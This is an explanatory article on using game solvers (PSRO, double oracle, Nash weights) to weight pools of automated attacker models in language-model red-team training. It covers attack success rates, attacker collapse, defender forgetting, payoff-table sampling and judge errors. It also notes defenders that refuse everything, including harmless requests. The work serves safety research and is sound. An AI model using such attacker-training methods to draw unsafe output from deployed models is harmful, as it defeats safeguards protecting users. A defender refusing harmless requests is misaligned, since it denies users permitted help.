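# Game solvers for weighting attacker pools in language model red-team training

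## Attackers, defenders and the problem of how to mix them

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its faults before a hostile user does. An attack on a language model is usually a prompt worded to get an answer the developer wants the model to withhold. People first wrote these prompts by hand, and many still do. In red-team training, a second language model writes the attacks, and the developer uses the successful ones to make the first model safer. When there are several attackers, saved at different stages or built around different styles of attack, the developer has to decide how often to use each one against the model in training. One family of methods uses game theory to decide this. These methods measure how well every attacker does against every saved version of the model, treat the resulting grid of numbers as a game, and solve the game for the proportions in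 which to mix the attackers.

An attacker is a model or a fixed method that writes prompts meant to draw unsafe output from the defender, the language model that the developer wants to answer safely. A judge, usually a classifier or another language model, scores each response as safe or unsafe. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that get an unsafe score. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this setup, built at DeepMind, in which only the attacker learned. One copy of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, wrote questions, a chatbot built on the same model answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers.

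Later systems update both the attacker and the defender, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces text, receives a reward, and has its parameters updated to make high-scoring kinds of text more likely. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a judge scores each response from 1 (a refusal or a safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request). The attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4 and the defender's is (5 − score)/4, so the two always add up to 1. A defender could earn the maximum reward by refusing everything. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) guards against that by mixing in harmless requests that the attacker has reworded to look harmful, and the defender loses reward when it refuses one.

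*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) trains an attacker and a defender over 12 rounds per run. In each round, the attacker, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours. The defender, a smaller model named Phi-4-mini, answers them, and a classifier marks each attack 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. After one update, the attacker writes a new batch and is updated again. The defender is then trained on pairs of answers. For up to 64 of the successful attacks, training shifts it away from the harmful answer it gave and towards a short refusal. Up to 32 further pairs train it to prefer answering harmless requests over refusing them.

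### Why one attacker is not enough

A single attacker can settle on one framing because of how its attacks are rewarded. In Tava's set-up, each attack's credit is its reward minus the average reward for the group of attacks on the same behaviour, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attacks succeed and all 4 use the same framing. Each success gets a credit of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the update moves the attacker towards that framing. A different approach that failed this time, but might have worked with some polishing, is discouraged along with the other failures. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which describes a training system of the same type, also says that the objective rewards whatever framing reliably works and "provides no gradient toward alternative strategies".

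Researchers noticed this narrowing early. Perez and colleagues' untrained attacker drew an offensive reply with 3.7% of its questions. Their most aggressively trained one managed over 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, reprinted a similar breakdown from earlier work for an attacker trained against a fixed target: 54.7% of its attacks were about stealing and 23.1% about killing. These historical figures illustrate narrowing well, but they shouldn't be read as rates for a current system. Narrowing can also go further than a favourite theme. When *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) removed the part of the reward that rewarded variety, its prompt generator collapsed onto a very narrow set of prompts, some of them just a couple of ordinary words repeated.

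The evidence is mixed on whether a defender that learns keeps the attacker from narrowing. It might, because a trick stops working once the defender reliably refuses it. Liu and colleagues compared an attacker trained against a fixed defender with self-play, where one model takes both roles and keeps learning in both. The attacker facing the fixed defender drifted into a few dominant patterns, such as disinformation campaigns, almost regardless of the request it started from. Self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse on a measure of semantic similarity. Tava's defender also kept learning, but its attacker still narrowed. After 12 rounds, the spread of the attacker's attempts on a given behaviour was 63%, 61% and 63% of the untrained attacker's in the three runs, while its success rate against a frozen copy of the original defender had risen by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points.

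I̶These two results can both be true.

Liu and colleagues compared one trained attacker with another, and Tava compared a trained attacker with an untrained one, so a learning defender may slow the narrowing without stopping it. Tava's evidence is also limited. It covers 26 test behaviours and one pairing of models, and Tava decided to stop after looking at interim results. In two of the three runs, diversity rose well above its starting level before it fell. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), tests six possible sources of the narrowing, including the judge's scoring and the diversity measure itself.

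Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) call this failure attack strategy collapse in *DACE*. They sort attacks into a grid of 120 cells, 12 risk categories by 10 attack styles, and divide the entropy of the attacker's spread over the cells by the logarithm of 120. The ratio is 1 when the attacks are evenly spread and 0 when they are all in one cell. An attacker has collapsed when its ratio falls below a set threshold. By their count, the attacker in MAGIC, an earlier co-training system, reached only 45.83% of the cells late in training, even though its wording was varied enough by the usual text measures. Its success rate against four unseen defenders fell from 43.9% at training step 150 to 14.3% at step 300, below the 33.5% of an untrained attacker. A drop that large is hard to attribute to presentation, even though MAGIC is the baseline in a paper about its successor and such papers tend to make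 baselines look bad.

The second failure is defense adversarial forgetting, in which the defender loses its resistance to earlier attacks while it trains on newer ones. To measure it, Yu and colleagues take the attacks that beat the defender at some early step, replay them later, and average the change in success rate. Taken literally, this test is lenient, because a defender that learned to block an attack and then completely lost that ability would be back where it started and score zero. In a more direct comparison, they switched off the part of their system that feeds old attacks back into training, and early attacks succeeded 3.4 times as often as against the full system. The absolute loss may be modest, since in a separate test earlier attackers beat the full system's later defenders less than 2% of the time. Yu and colleagues argue that the two failures reinforce each other, because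 a collapsed attacker trains a narrow defender, which steers the attacker back to the same few cells.

Attackers can also forget strategies that used to work. *DARWIN* (2026) points out that this may happen when an attacker's skill is stored in the parameters of a model that is constantly retrained. The natural response is to keep old versions. A pool is the set of saved attackers, or of saved defenders, that a developer keeps during training. Its weights, called a meta-strategy in the technical literature, are the probabilities of sampling each member during training.

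### Three attack styles and three defenders

An invented example shows why the weights matter. A developer has three attack styles, A, B and C, and three defenders, a, b and c, each trained on the style with the matching letter. Against defenders not trained on them, A succeeds 60% of the time, B 40% and C 30%. Each style always fails against the defender trained on it.

| Attack success rate | Defender a | Defender b | Defender c |
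|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Style B | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Style C | 30% | 30% | 0% |

A grid like this, with one measured score for each pairing of a saved attacker with a saved defender, is a payoff table. It defines a meta-game in which the attacking side picks an attacker from its pool (a row), the defending side picks a defender from its own (a column), and the cell gives the result. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side gains what the other loses. Wang and colleagues' rewards add up to 1 instead of 0, but subtracting a half from each makes them add up to 0 without changing either side's incentives. Extra rewards for variety or correct formatting mean that training is no longer zero-sum, but a table that records only attack success still is.

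A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or weighted pool of opponents. In this table, the attacker's best response is style B against defender a and style A against b or c. A defender's worst case is its ASR when the attacker plays the best response, which is 40% for a and 60% for both b and c. Defender a also has the lowest average ASR over the three styles, 23.3%. It completely blocks style A, the most successful attack, so a developer who tested it on style A alone would see a perfect score and miss its 40% ASR against style B.

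Suppose the developer uses latest-only training, where each side trains only against the opponent's newest version. If the defender starts at a, the attacker's best response is B. The defender then moves to b, the attacker to A, and the defender back to a. This cycle can repeat forever without the attacker ever using style C, which beats both a and b 30% of the time. Each side can therefore keep improving against the other's latest version without making overall progress. The example is built to produce this cycle, since each defender resists exactly one style and forgets the rest, whereas real defenders keep at least some of what they learned.

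A player can avoid the chase by randomising. A mixed strategy is a choice of moves by fixed probabilities, and a set of weights over a pool is exactly that. Write $M_{ij}$ for the ASR of attacker $i$ against defender $j$, $p_i$ for the weight on attacker $i$, and $q_j$ for the weight on defender $j$. The expected ASR is

$$V(p,q)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_i\,M_{ij}\,q_j .$$

If the defending side uses defender a half the time and defender b the other half, style A succeeds 30% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. The worst case is now 30%, which is better than with any single defender. In practice a developer will probably release one model rather than a random mix of three, so the weights on defenders mostly give the next attacker a varied set of targets, and the weights on attackers shape what the next defender learns.

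A Nash equilibrium is a pair of weightings from which neither side gains by changing its own alone. For a table of attack success rates, that means weights $p^*$ and $q^*$ such that

$$V(p,q^*)\;\le\;V(p^*,q^*)\;\le\;V(p^*,q)\qquad\text{for all } p \text{ and } q.$$

The left half means that no other attacker weights would raise the success rate, and the right half means that no other defender weights would lower it.

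Some of the appeal comes from a proof by Liu and colleagues that if attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium in the full game, where the attacker may write any prompt, the defender's response to every prompt is safe by the reward model's standard. The proof assumes that a plain refusal earns a reward of zero. The defender can always refuse, so at equilibrium it averages at least zero, and if some prompt still drew a negative score, the attacker would gain by switching to it. The equilibrium of a payoff table gives a much weaker guarantee because it covers only the attackers in the pool. If the table has rows for A, B and C, the guarantee does not extend to some style D that nobody has tried. Its value therefore depends on how good the pool is and how faithfully the judge's scores track real harm.

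Most weightings are not equilibria, and exploitability measures how far off they are. Ma and colleagues define it as the total that both sides could gain by switching to best responses. In terms of ASR, the attacker's possible gain is the highest reachable rate minus the current one, and the defender's is the current rate minus the lowest reachable one. The current rate cancels when the two gains are added:

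$$\text{Exploitability}(p,q)=\max_{p'}V(p',q)\;-\;\min_{q'}V(p,q').$$

Exploitability is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If both sides in the example sample uniformly, giving every pool member the same weight, the expected ASR is 28.9%. The attacker could raise it to 40% by playing only style A, and the defender could lower it to 23.3% by playing only a, so the exploitability is 16.7 percentage points. This figure, too, counts only switches to existing pool members, and a newly trained attacker might gain more.

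The next defender will train against some mixture of A, B and C, and the mixture determines which weaknesses training has a chance to fix. Putting all the weight on A targets the most successful attack but would probably produce another copy of defender a. Equal weights are simple and don't require a payoff table. A meta-solver, the rule that turns a payoff table into weights, may produce a less obvious mixture. The Nash equilibrium of this table puts the most weight on C, the weakest of the three attacks. The developer has to decide which of these weights to use, and whether the choice makes enough difference to justify measuring the table.

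## The training loop that grows the two pools

A payoff table covers only attackers and defenders that already exist. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a training loop that uses the table to decide what the next attacker and defender should train against, then adds the new attacker and defender to the table. In this literature, an oracle is any procedure that returns a best response, which for language models is usually a reinforcement learning run.

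The loop starts with one attacker and one defender, perhaps a model prompted to write attacks and the chat model the developer wants to make safer. The developer measures the attacker's ASR against the defender, which gives a one-cell table, and each model gets a weight of 100%. A new attacker then trains against the defender pool, with the developer drawing a defender according to the weights for each attempt. A new defender trains against the attacker pool in the same way. Both join their pools, the developer measures the missing cells, and the meta-solver computes new weights from the larger table.

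```
attackers = [first attacker]
defenders = [first defender]
table     = ASR of every attacker against every defender
p, q      = meta_solver(table)     # attacker weights, defender weights

repeat until neither side improves, or the budget runs out:
    new_attacker = train to raise ASR, drawing defenders by q
    new_defender = train to lower ASR, drawing attackers by p
    add new_attacker to attackers
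    add new_defender to defenders
    measure the missing row and column of table
    p, q = meta_solver(table)

return attackers, defenders, p, q
```

Old pool members never change, so each new model has a fixed target, unlike in self-play, where the opponent keeps changing. But someone has to store every version and measure new table cells on each pass. With n members in each pool, one pass adds 2n + 1 cells.

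### From double oracle to PSRO

The loop is based on the double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003 for planning against an adversary. Their game had too many strategies to write out as a table, so the method solved a small table, found each side's best response from the full game, added both responses to the table and solved it again. According to the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024), researchers evolving competing populations of programs were working on a similar problem at about the same time. Their populations would lose traits that had stopped being useful but later became useful again, so the researchers built archives of old strategies to prevent this. Yu and colleagues measured much the same forgetting in defenders.

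*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced PSRO, which loosens three requirements of double oracle. PSRO approximates best responses with reinforcement learning, estimates payoffs from simulated play, and allows any rule for setting the weights instead of requiring a Nash equilibrium.

With that last change, several familiar training schemes become the same loop with different weights. For a pool of n defenders, latest-only training sets

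$$q=(0,\dots,0,1),$$

and uniform sampling sets

$$q=(1/n,\dots,1/n).$$

Lanctot and colleagues equate the uniform version with fictitious play, an older method in which each player responds to the opponent's average past behaviour. They also distinguish training against a frozen copy of the newest opponent from training against one that is still learning, as in self-play. None of these schemes needs the payoff table to set its weights, so a developer who uses one can skip measuring it. The table is worth measuring only if solved weights lead to better new members than these schemes do.

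### The guarantee, and the bumps on the way

The double oracle loop is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium if the game has finitely many deterministic strategies and the oracle always returns an exact best response. Each pass either adds a new strategy to at least one pool, which can happen only finitely many times, or finds nothing new. If it finds nothing new, no strategy in the full game improves on the current weights, so they are a Nash equilibrium of the full game. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) gives this argument, but also proves that the loop needs exponentially many passes in some sequential games under certain tie-breaking rules.

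The invented table of three attack styles and three defenders is small enough to follow double oracle by hand. In this example, those styles and defenders make up the full game, the pools start with style A and defender a, and the oracle chooses exact best responses. The table below gives the computed weights at each stage and their exploitability in percentage points, now counting switches to any strategy in the full game.

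| Attacker pool | Defender pool | Attacker weights | Defender weights | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a | A 100% | a 100% | 40 |
| A, B | a | B 100% | a 100% | 40 |
| A, B | a, b | A 40%, B 60% | a 60%, b 40% | 6 |
| A, B, C | a, b | C 100% | a 60%, b 40% | 30 |
| A, B, C | a, b, c | A 22%, B 33%, C 44% | a 56%, b 33%, c 11% | 0 |

The loop adds style C in its third pass because C beats the 60/40 mix of defenders 30% of the time, while A and B each beat it only 24% of the time. Uniform sampling adds C in the fourth or fifth pass, depending on how a tie breaks, if repeated copies stay in the pool. Latest-only training never adds C.

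In the fourth row, exploitability rises from 6 points to 30. C is the only attacker that does equally well against both defenders in the pool, so the solver gives it all the weight. But defender c, which nobody has trained yet, blocks C completely, so weights that are optimal for the small table are poor for the full game. A developer who ran out of budget here and trained a final defender on these weights would get defender c, which fails against style A 60% of the time.

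McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give an even smaller example, in which exploitability doubles from 2 to 4 after one pass. Their remedy is to solve a separate game for each side. In the game that sets the attacker weights, the attacker may use only its pool, but the defender may use anything in the full game. The game that sets the defender weights reverses these restrictions. This lowers exploitability to 4/3 in their example, and in the table above it would give 40, 16, 6, 3.3 and 0, with no increase. A larger pool still allows every mixture that the smaller pool allowed, so the best achievable worst case can't get worse.

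The weights can't be checked against everything in the full game, because nobody can list every defender that training might produce. The scalable version, anytime PSRO, trains one stand-in opponent and keeps adjusting the weights against it as it learns. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024) prove in *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that if the stand-in is always an exact best response and the weights come within ε of the least exploitable ones, exploitability never rises by more than 2ε from one pass to the next. In practice the stand-in gets only a few updates at a time, so the proof doesn't apply. The survey by Bighashdel and colleagues also reports the more basic objection that a pool's least exploitable mixture improves or stays the same as the pool grows, regardless of which weights were used to train its members. The steady decline in exploitability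 is therefore a reason to *report* that mixture when the loop stops, but it doesn't show that the next attacker should train against it.

### Choosing which new member to keep

A best response can exploit the current weights very well and still add little to the pool. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the loop to train several candidates and keep the one that improves the pool most. This method, Global PSRO, scores a pool by its population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its members can reach against opponents from the full game. For a pool of defenders, this corresponds to the lowest worst-case ASR that any mixture of them could achieve.

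Each round has two phases. The first generates several sets of weights, one from an ordinary meta-solver and the rest at random, and trains a response to each. A single network produces all the responses by taking the weights as an extra input, which requires less compute than training separate models. The second phase estimates what the population exploitability would be if each candidate response were added to the pool, using the same kind of stand-in opponent as anytime PSRO. The candidate with the lowest estimate joins the pool, along with the stand-in that trained against it.

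The theory behind this applies to every solver that uses only the payoff table, including uniform sampling. For any such solver and any number N, Zhang and colleagues construct a game with N strategies in which the loop either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding all N. They can build these games so that the loop would finish in a few passes with better weights. The games are designed to be hard for the solver, and the proof doesn't show how often real training problems resemble them. Still, it shows that no formula using only the payoff table can avoid the problem in every game.

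Global PSRO's measured gains are large in big games. In the 13-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding card game, it reached an estimated population exploitability of 0.046 (lower is better) after 153.6 million steps of play. The loop with Nash weights reached 0.193, anytime PSRO 0.191, and uniform sampling 0.230. The strongest competing method, which also stores its whole pool in one network, reached 0.132. That method was ahead early in training, at 0.244 to Global PSRO's 0.305 after 19.2 million steps. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game, Nash weights did as well as Global PSRO or slightly better. When Zhang and colleagues kept the candidates but chose among them at random, much of the advantage disappeared, so the benefit seems to come from the selection and not just from having more candidates.

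These results come from four runs per method on card and dice games. Red-team training would need several candidate attackers per round, each tested against a defender that is still being trained. The candidates could probably share a model, with the weights described in its prompt, but someone would have to show that the attacks change with the description.

### How far the conditions hold for language models

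The full game behind red-team training is finite but far too large to enumerate. An attacker that writes prompts of 50 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10²⁵⁰ possible prompts, and a deterministic defender is a rule that assigns a response to every one of them. Double oracle is guaranteed to run out of new strategies eventually, but that guarantee is useless at this scale. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues point out that in a generalised rock-paper-scissors game whose equilibrium uses every move, a loop that adds one deterministic strategy at a time has to add all of them.

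The situation is less hopeless than the raw count suggests, for two reasons. Many prompts are variations on the same trick, so a modest pool might cover most of the differences that matter. A language model attacker also plays a mixed strategy, because it samples a different prompt each time. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues found that adding a stochastic policy to the pool in each pass, alongside the usual best response, often lowered exploitability much faster in card and dice games. A varied attacker may bring some of this benefit without that addition. It would lose the benefit if its prompts narrowed as Tava and others observed, because its strategy would then be close to a pure one.

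Training also can't find exact best responses, but the theory allows some error. If each training run gets within ε of the best possible score, the loop stops at weights from which neither side can gain more than ε, provided that the models trained against the actual weights. This is a theorem from *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026). An ε of 5 percentage points would be acceptable, but ε is the gap between the ASR an attacker reached and the highest ASR any attacker could have reached, and nobody knows the second number.

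A failed training run can therefore look the same as convergence. If three new attackers in a row do no better than the old ones, the defenders may be close to an equilibrium, or reinforcement learning may have got stuck on one framing. The survey calls this outcome a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium, meaning "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE". Exploitability measured with a trained attacker is likewise only a lower bound, and a weak attacker makes it misleadingly small.

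The survey's condition for the loop to converge with imperfect oracles is that each pass has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. This is easy to meet in a card game, but it is doubtful that an attacker that has collapsed, as MAGIC's did, would meet it. A developer can at least catch the clearest failures by comparing each new attacker with the old ones against the same weighted defenders. If the new attacker doesn't score higher than the best old one, it isn't a better response, and another training run from a different starting point may be more useful than adding it to the table as a new row.

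The response can also be code written by a language model, rather than a policy trained with reinforcement learning. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write each new strategy as a program after reading either its current opponents' code or a summary of how they play. They ran 20 passes on rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws and tested the final mixtures against 43 hand-written programs. The mixture's worst average loss to any of these programs was 25 points when a search procedure repeatedly revised the code and 67 when each program was written only once, so feedback from play helped. The worst average loss for a PSRO baseline with neural networks was 423 points.

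This is encouraging for prompted attackers, which could read a description of the weighted defenders and revise their attacks in the same way. But a safety judge makes scoring errors that don't arise in rock-paper-scissors.

The zero-sum condition can conflict with the need to penalize defenders for refusing harmless requests. If the payoff is ASR alone, the loop could add a defender that refuses everything on its first pass and stop at an equilibrium where ASR is zero but the product is useless. The usual penalty for wrongful refusals prevents this, but if the attacker earns nothing from those refusals, the game is no longer zero-sum. It can then have several equilibria with different values, and weights from one of them carry no worst-case guarantee. One solution is to allow only defenders that stay within a set limit on wrongful refusals, which leaves ASR as the sole payoff. The guarantee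 then covers only those defenders.

### A mixture of defenders and a single deployed model

The loop returns two pools and a set of weights for each, and its guarantee applies to the weighted mixtures. To use the defender mixture as the theory assumes, a developer would draw one defender at random, according to the weights, for each conversation. In the worked example, the final mixture limits every attack style to a 26.7% success rate, while the best single defender has a worst case of 40%.

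A developer who ships only one model could train a new defender on the final attacker weights. If training succeeds, the new defender's ASR against that mix of attackers is no higher than the defender mixture's, but its ASR against other attackers can be higher than the mixture's worst case. In the example, defenders a, b and c all have an ASR of exactly 26.7% against the final attacker weights, so training could just as well end at c, which fails 60% of the time against style A. In general, all the strategies in one side's equilibrium mixture do equally well against the other side's equilibrium weights, so those weights are a poor guide to which defender to ship.

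One model could in principle behave exactly like the mixture. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek rely on Kuhn's theorem, which says that a player who remembers everything it has seen and done can replace a random choice among whole strategies with one strategy that randomises at each step. For a single prompt x and response y, the equivalent model is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_j q_j\,\pi_j(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_j(y\mid x)$ is the probability that defender $j$ gives response $y$. In a longer conversation, the weights shift towards the defenders most likely to have given the earlier replies. A model that copied this behaviour accurately would inherit the whole guarantee.

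A single model that reproduced the mixture would also be a strange thing to build, because it would have to give the mixture's unsafe answers at the right rate. A developer who has three defenders, each resistant to a different attack, would rather teach one model the safe answer in each case. The game allows this because a defender reads the prompt before it answers, whereas rock-paper-scissors players have to randomise because they choose without seeing the opponent's move. A good enough defender has no need to randomise, except perhaps on prompts that harmless and malicious users would word identically. The mixture helps in the example only because no available defender resists two styles at once. If training could produce one that did well against all three, the loop would add it and move most of the weight to it, and the gap between the mixture and the best single model would shrink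 or vanish.

The direct evidence on how large the gap is in practice comes from a different kind of game, laser tag. Lanctot and colleagues trained agents on three maps with a parallel approximation of PSRO and measured how much reward they lost when they met agents from a separate training run. The full mixture lost 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%, while the most advanced single policy lost 14.7%, 27% and 11.8%. The mixture did better on the first two maps and the single policy on the third, though Lanctot and colleagues take the results to show the importance of the mixture. On every map, the single policy also lost much less than agents trained only against each other's latest versions, which lost between 34% and 72%. So a single model can keep a good part of the benefit of training against the pool, although agents from another training run are a much milder test than an attacker looking for the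 worst case.

The safest course for a red-team developer is to treat the model that will ship as one more defender, with its own column in the payoff table for its results against every saved attacker. The highest number in that column matters more than the weighted average. A new attacker trained against that model alone would be an even harder test, because the attackers in the pool were all trained against other defenders.

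## Measuring the payoff table

Each number in a payoff table is an average over many dialogues. To fill one cell, a developer fixes an attacker, a defender and a set of harmful requests. If $z_k$ is the judge's label in dialogue $k$, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, the entry after $m$ dialogues is

$$\hat M_{ij}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k .$$

The hat marks an estimate of the true rate $M_{ij}$, which the developer would only get from an unlimited number of dialogues.

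Every cell needs the same requests, number of turns and decoding settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the responses are. Otherwise, a difference between two cells may come from the settings rather than the models. The number of tries per request also matters. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 responses to each request without changing its wording and measured an ASR of 50% with a language model as judge. The ASR was 100% with keyword matching, which typically counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

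### Success rates and harm scores

ASR counts a hedged, partial answer the same as a complete one if the judge calls both unsafe. The alternative is to average a continuous score. Ma and colleagues define their game with a reward between 0 and 1, and Wang and colleagues' 1-to-5 scores can be converted to the same range. But an average score is harder to interpret. With Wang and colleagues' converted scores, an entry of 0.25 could mean that the defender fully complied in a quarter of the dialogues, or that every response scored 2 out of 5.

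The choice can change the weights. In the invented table of three attack styles, suppose successes with style A are usually partial answers and average a harm score of 0.5, while successes with B average 0.75 and those with C average 1. Failures score 0.

| Style | ASR against the other two defenders | Harm score of a success | Average harm score | Weight from ASR | Weight from harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
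| A | 60% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 22% | 33% |
| B | 40% | 0.75 | 0.30 | 33% | 33% |
| C | 30% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 44% | 33% |

The three styles now do equal damage on average, so they get equal weights. The defender weights change even more, from 56%, 33% and 11% to a third each, so the next attacker would meet defender c three times as often. ASR is probably the better default, because people can check a yes-or-no label more easily than a score of 0.6. A developer who cares about severity can compute both tables from the same dialogues and see whether the weights differ.

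### How many dialogues an entry needs

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to stray from the truth. For $m$ independent results between 0 and 1, the chance of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. A table with $K$ entries has $K$ chances to go wrong, and the union bound says that the chance of at least one large error is no more than the sum of the separate chances, $2Ke^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Keeping that below $\delta$ requires

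$$m\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) derives this bound for games that can only be measured by simulation. A 16-by-16 table has 256 entries. For all of them to be within 5 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, the formula gives $\ln(10{,}240)/0.005$, or 1,847 dialogues per entry and 472,832 in all. The table below gives the number per entry for other pool sizes and errors at 95% confidence.

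| Pool sizes | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 295 | 1,178 | 7,358 |
| 8 by 8 | 393 | 1,570 | 9,810 |
| 16 by 16 | 462 | 1,847 | 11,543 |

Larger pools raise the number per entry only slowly, but halving the error quadruples it.

The dialogues within a cell have to be independent. If a developer gets 1,847 dialogues by using 100 requests about 18 times each, the entry is accurate for those 100 requests but may be less accurate for harmful requests in general. Different cells can share requests, because the union bound doesn't require the cells to be independent. Assuming independence between cells would save only five dialogues per entry.

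If every estimated entry is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, the solved weights are nearly optimal against the pool. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, prove that at a Nash equilibrium of the estimated table, neither side can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ in the true table by switching strategy. For example, if the attacking side switches to another pool member, its estimated ASR doesn't rise. The new member's true ASR can be at most $\varepsilon$ above its estimate, and the true ASR of the current weights at most $\varepsilon$ below theirs, so the real gain is at most $2\varepsilon$. In a zero-sum table, even the sum of the two sides' gains is at most $2\varepsilon$, because any error in the current ASR adds to one side's gain and subtracts the same amount from the other's.

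So with 5-point errors, exploitability within the pools is at most 10 points. That isn't a very strong guarantee for 473,000 dialogues. Uniform weights, which need no payoff table, have an exploitability of 16.7 points in the three-style example.

Published game tables often fall well short of this standard. Tuyls and colleagues analysed three versions of the Go program AlphaGo, with between 63 and 133 games played per pairing. They could guarantee only that the win rates were within 15 percentage points of the truth, with 78% confidence. They also analysed a 3-by-3 table from a small poker game, which had 100 samples per entry. They calculated that reducing the error to 0.05 chips with 95% confidence would take 886,000 samples per entry, because payoffs in that game can range from −13 to 13 chips and 0.05 chips is only 0.2% of that range.

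The $2\varepsilon$ guarantee also does not bound how far the weights are from the true ones. Suppose a pool has two attackers and one defender, and the attackers' true ASRs are 30% and 31%. All the weight should go to the second attacker, but 1,847 dialogues with each would still rank them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. The attacking side would then lose only one percentage point of ASR, but the next defender would train on a completely different set of attacks. One can check how much the weights move by resampling the recorded dialogues many times and solving the table each time. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that such resampling can be too optimistic when the data are skewed or contain outliers.

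### Getting by with fewer dialogues

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable case, an ASR of 50%. Outcomes vary less from one dialogue to the next when the ASR is near 0% or 100%, and Bennett's inequality uses this lower variance to reduce the number of dialogues needed. With the form in *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald, 2022), an entry with a true ASR of 5% would need 466 dialogues instead of 1,847 if the developer knew the variance. Estimating the variance from the same dialogues requires somewhat more of them, but the reduction could still be large for a pool of well-trained defenders. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) shows that when outcomes don't vary at all, the number needed grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

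Adaptive methods sample in batches and stop measuring cells that can no longer affect the answer. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues drop any strategy that does worse than another against every opponent strategy. Mishra and colleagues found that this often removes few or no strategies. Their rule takes less computation and still gives guarantees for mixed equilibria, which matters here because attacker weights are usually mixed. In some of their tests, sampling with this rule found equilibria of similar quality with up to 50% fewer simulations than sampling without it.

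The number of samples needed also depends on the gaps between entries. *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* (2023) shows that for 2-by-2 tables, clear gaps can reduce this number, but it still scales as the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$ when entries are nearly tied.

Other adaptive samplers were designed for α-Rank, which ranks strategies with a model of evolutionary competition. In *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019), reasonably accurate rankings took about 1,000 samples per entry in the larger soccer and poker games. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (2021) proposes a sampler that picks the next entry by how likely a new sample is to change the ranking. A similar rule might work for attacker weights, but it would need adapting because these samplers mostly have to establish which of two payoffs is larger, while Nash weights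 also depend on the size of the difference.

### Errors that more dialogues cannot remove

More dialogues shrink the sampling error but leave the judge's mistakes in place. Let $t$ be the judge's recall, the share of unsafe responses that it labels unsafe, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of safe responses that it labels unsafe. With unlimited dialogues, the measured entry settles at

$$tM_{ij}+f\,(1-M_{ij})\;=\;f+(t-f)\,M_{ij}.$$

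If $t$ and $f$ are the same in every cell and $t$ is larger than $f$, the measured table is the true table rescaled and shifted, so it has the same equilibrium weights. The measured success rates can therefore be very inaccurate and still give the right weights, as long as the judge's errors don't depend on the attacker or the defender. But low recall shrinks the differences between cells, so it takes more dialogues to detect them.

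The errors can be large. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human majority labels on 596 responses from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. People labelled about 45% of the responses unsafe. Gao's precision and recall figures imply that a classifier trained for the task would report an ASR of 53%, while three small chat models prompted as judges would report 36%, 8% and 3%. The comparison probably favours the classifier, because Gao didn't tune the chat models' prompts and the responses came from a set built to validate that same classifier. Even so, every entry in a payoff table should come from the same judge.

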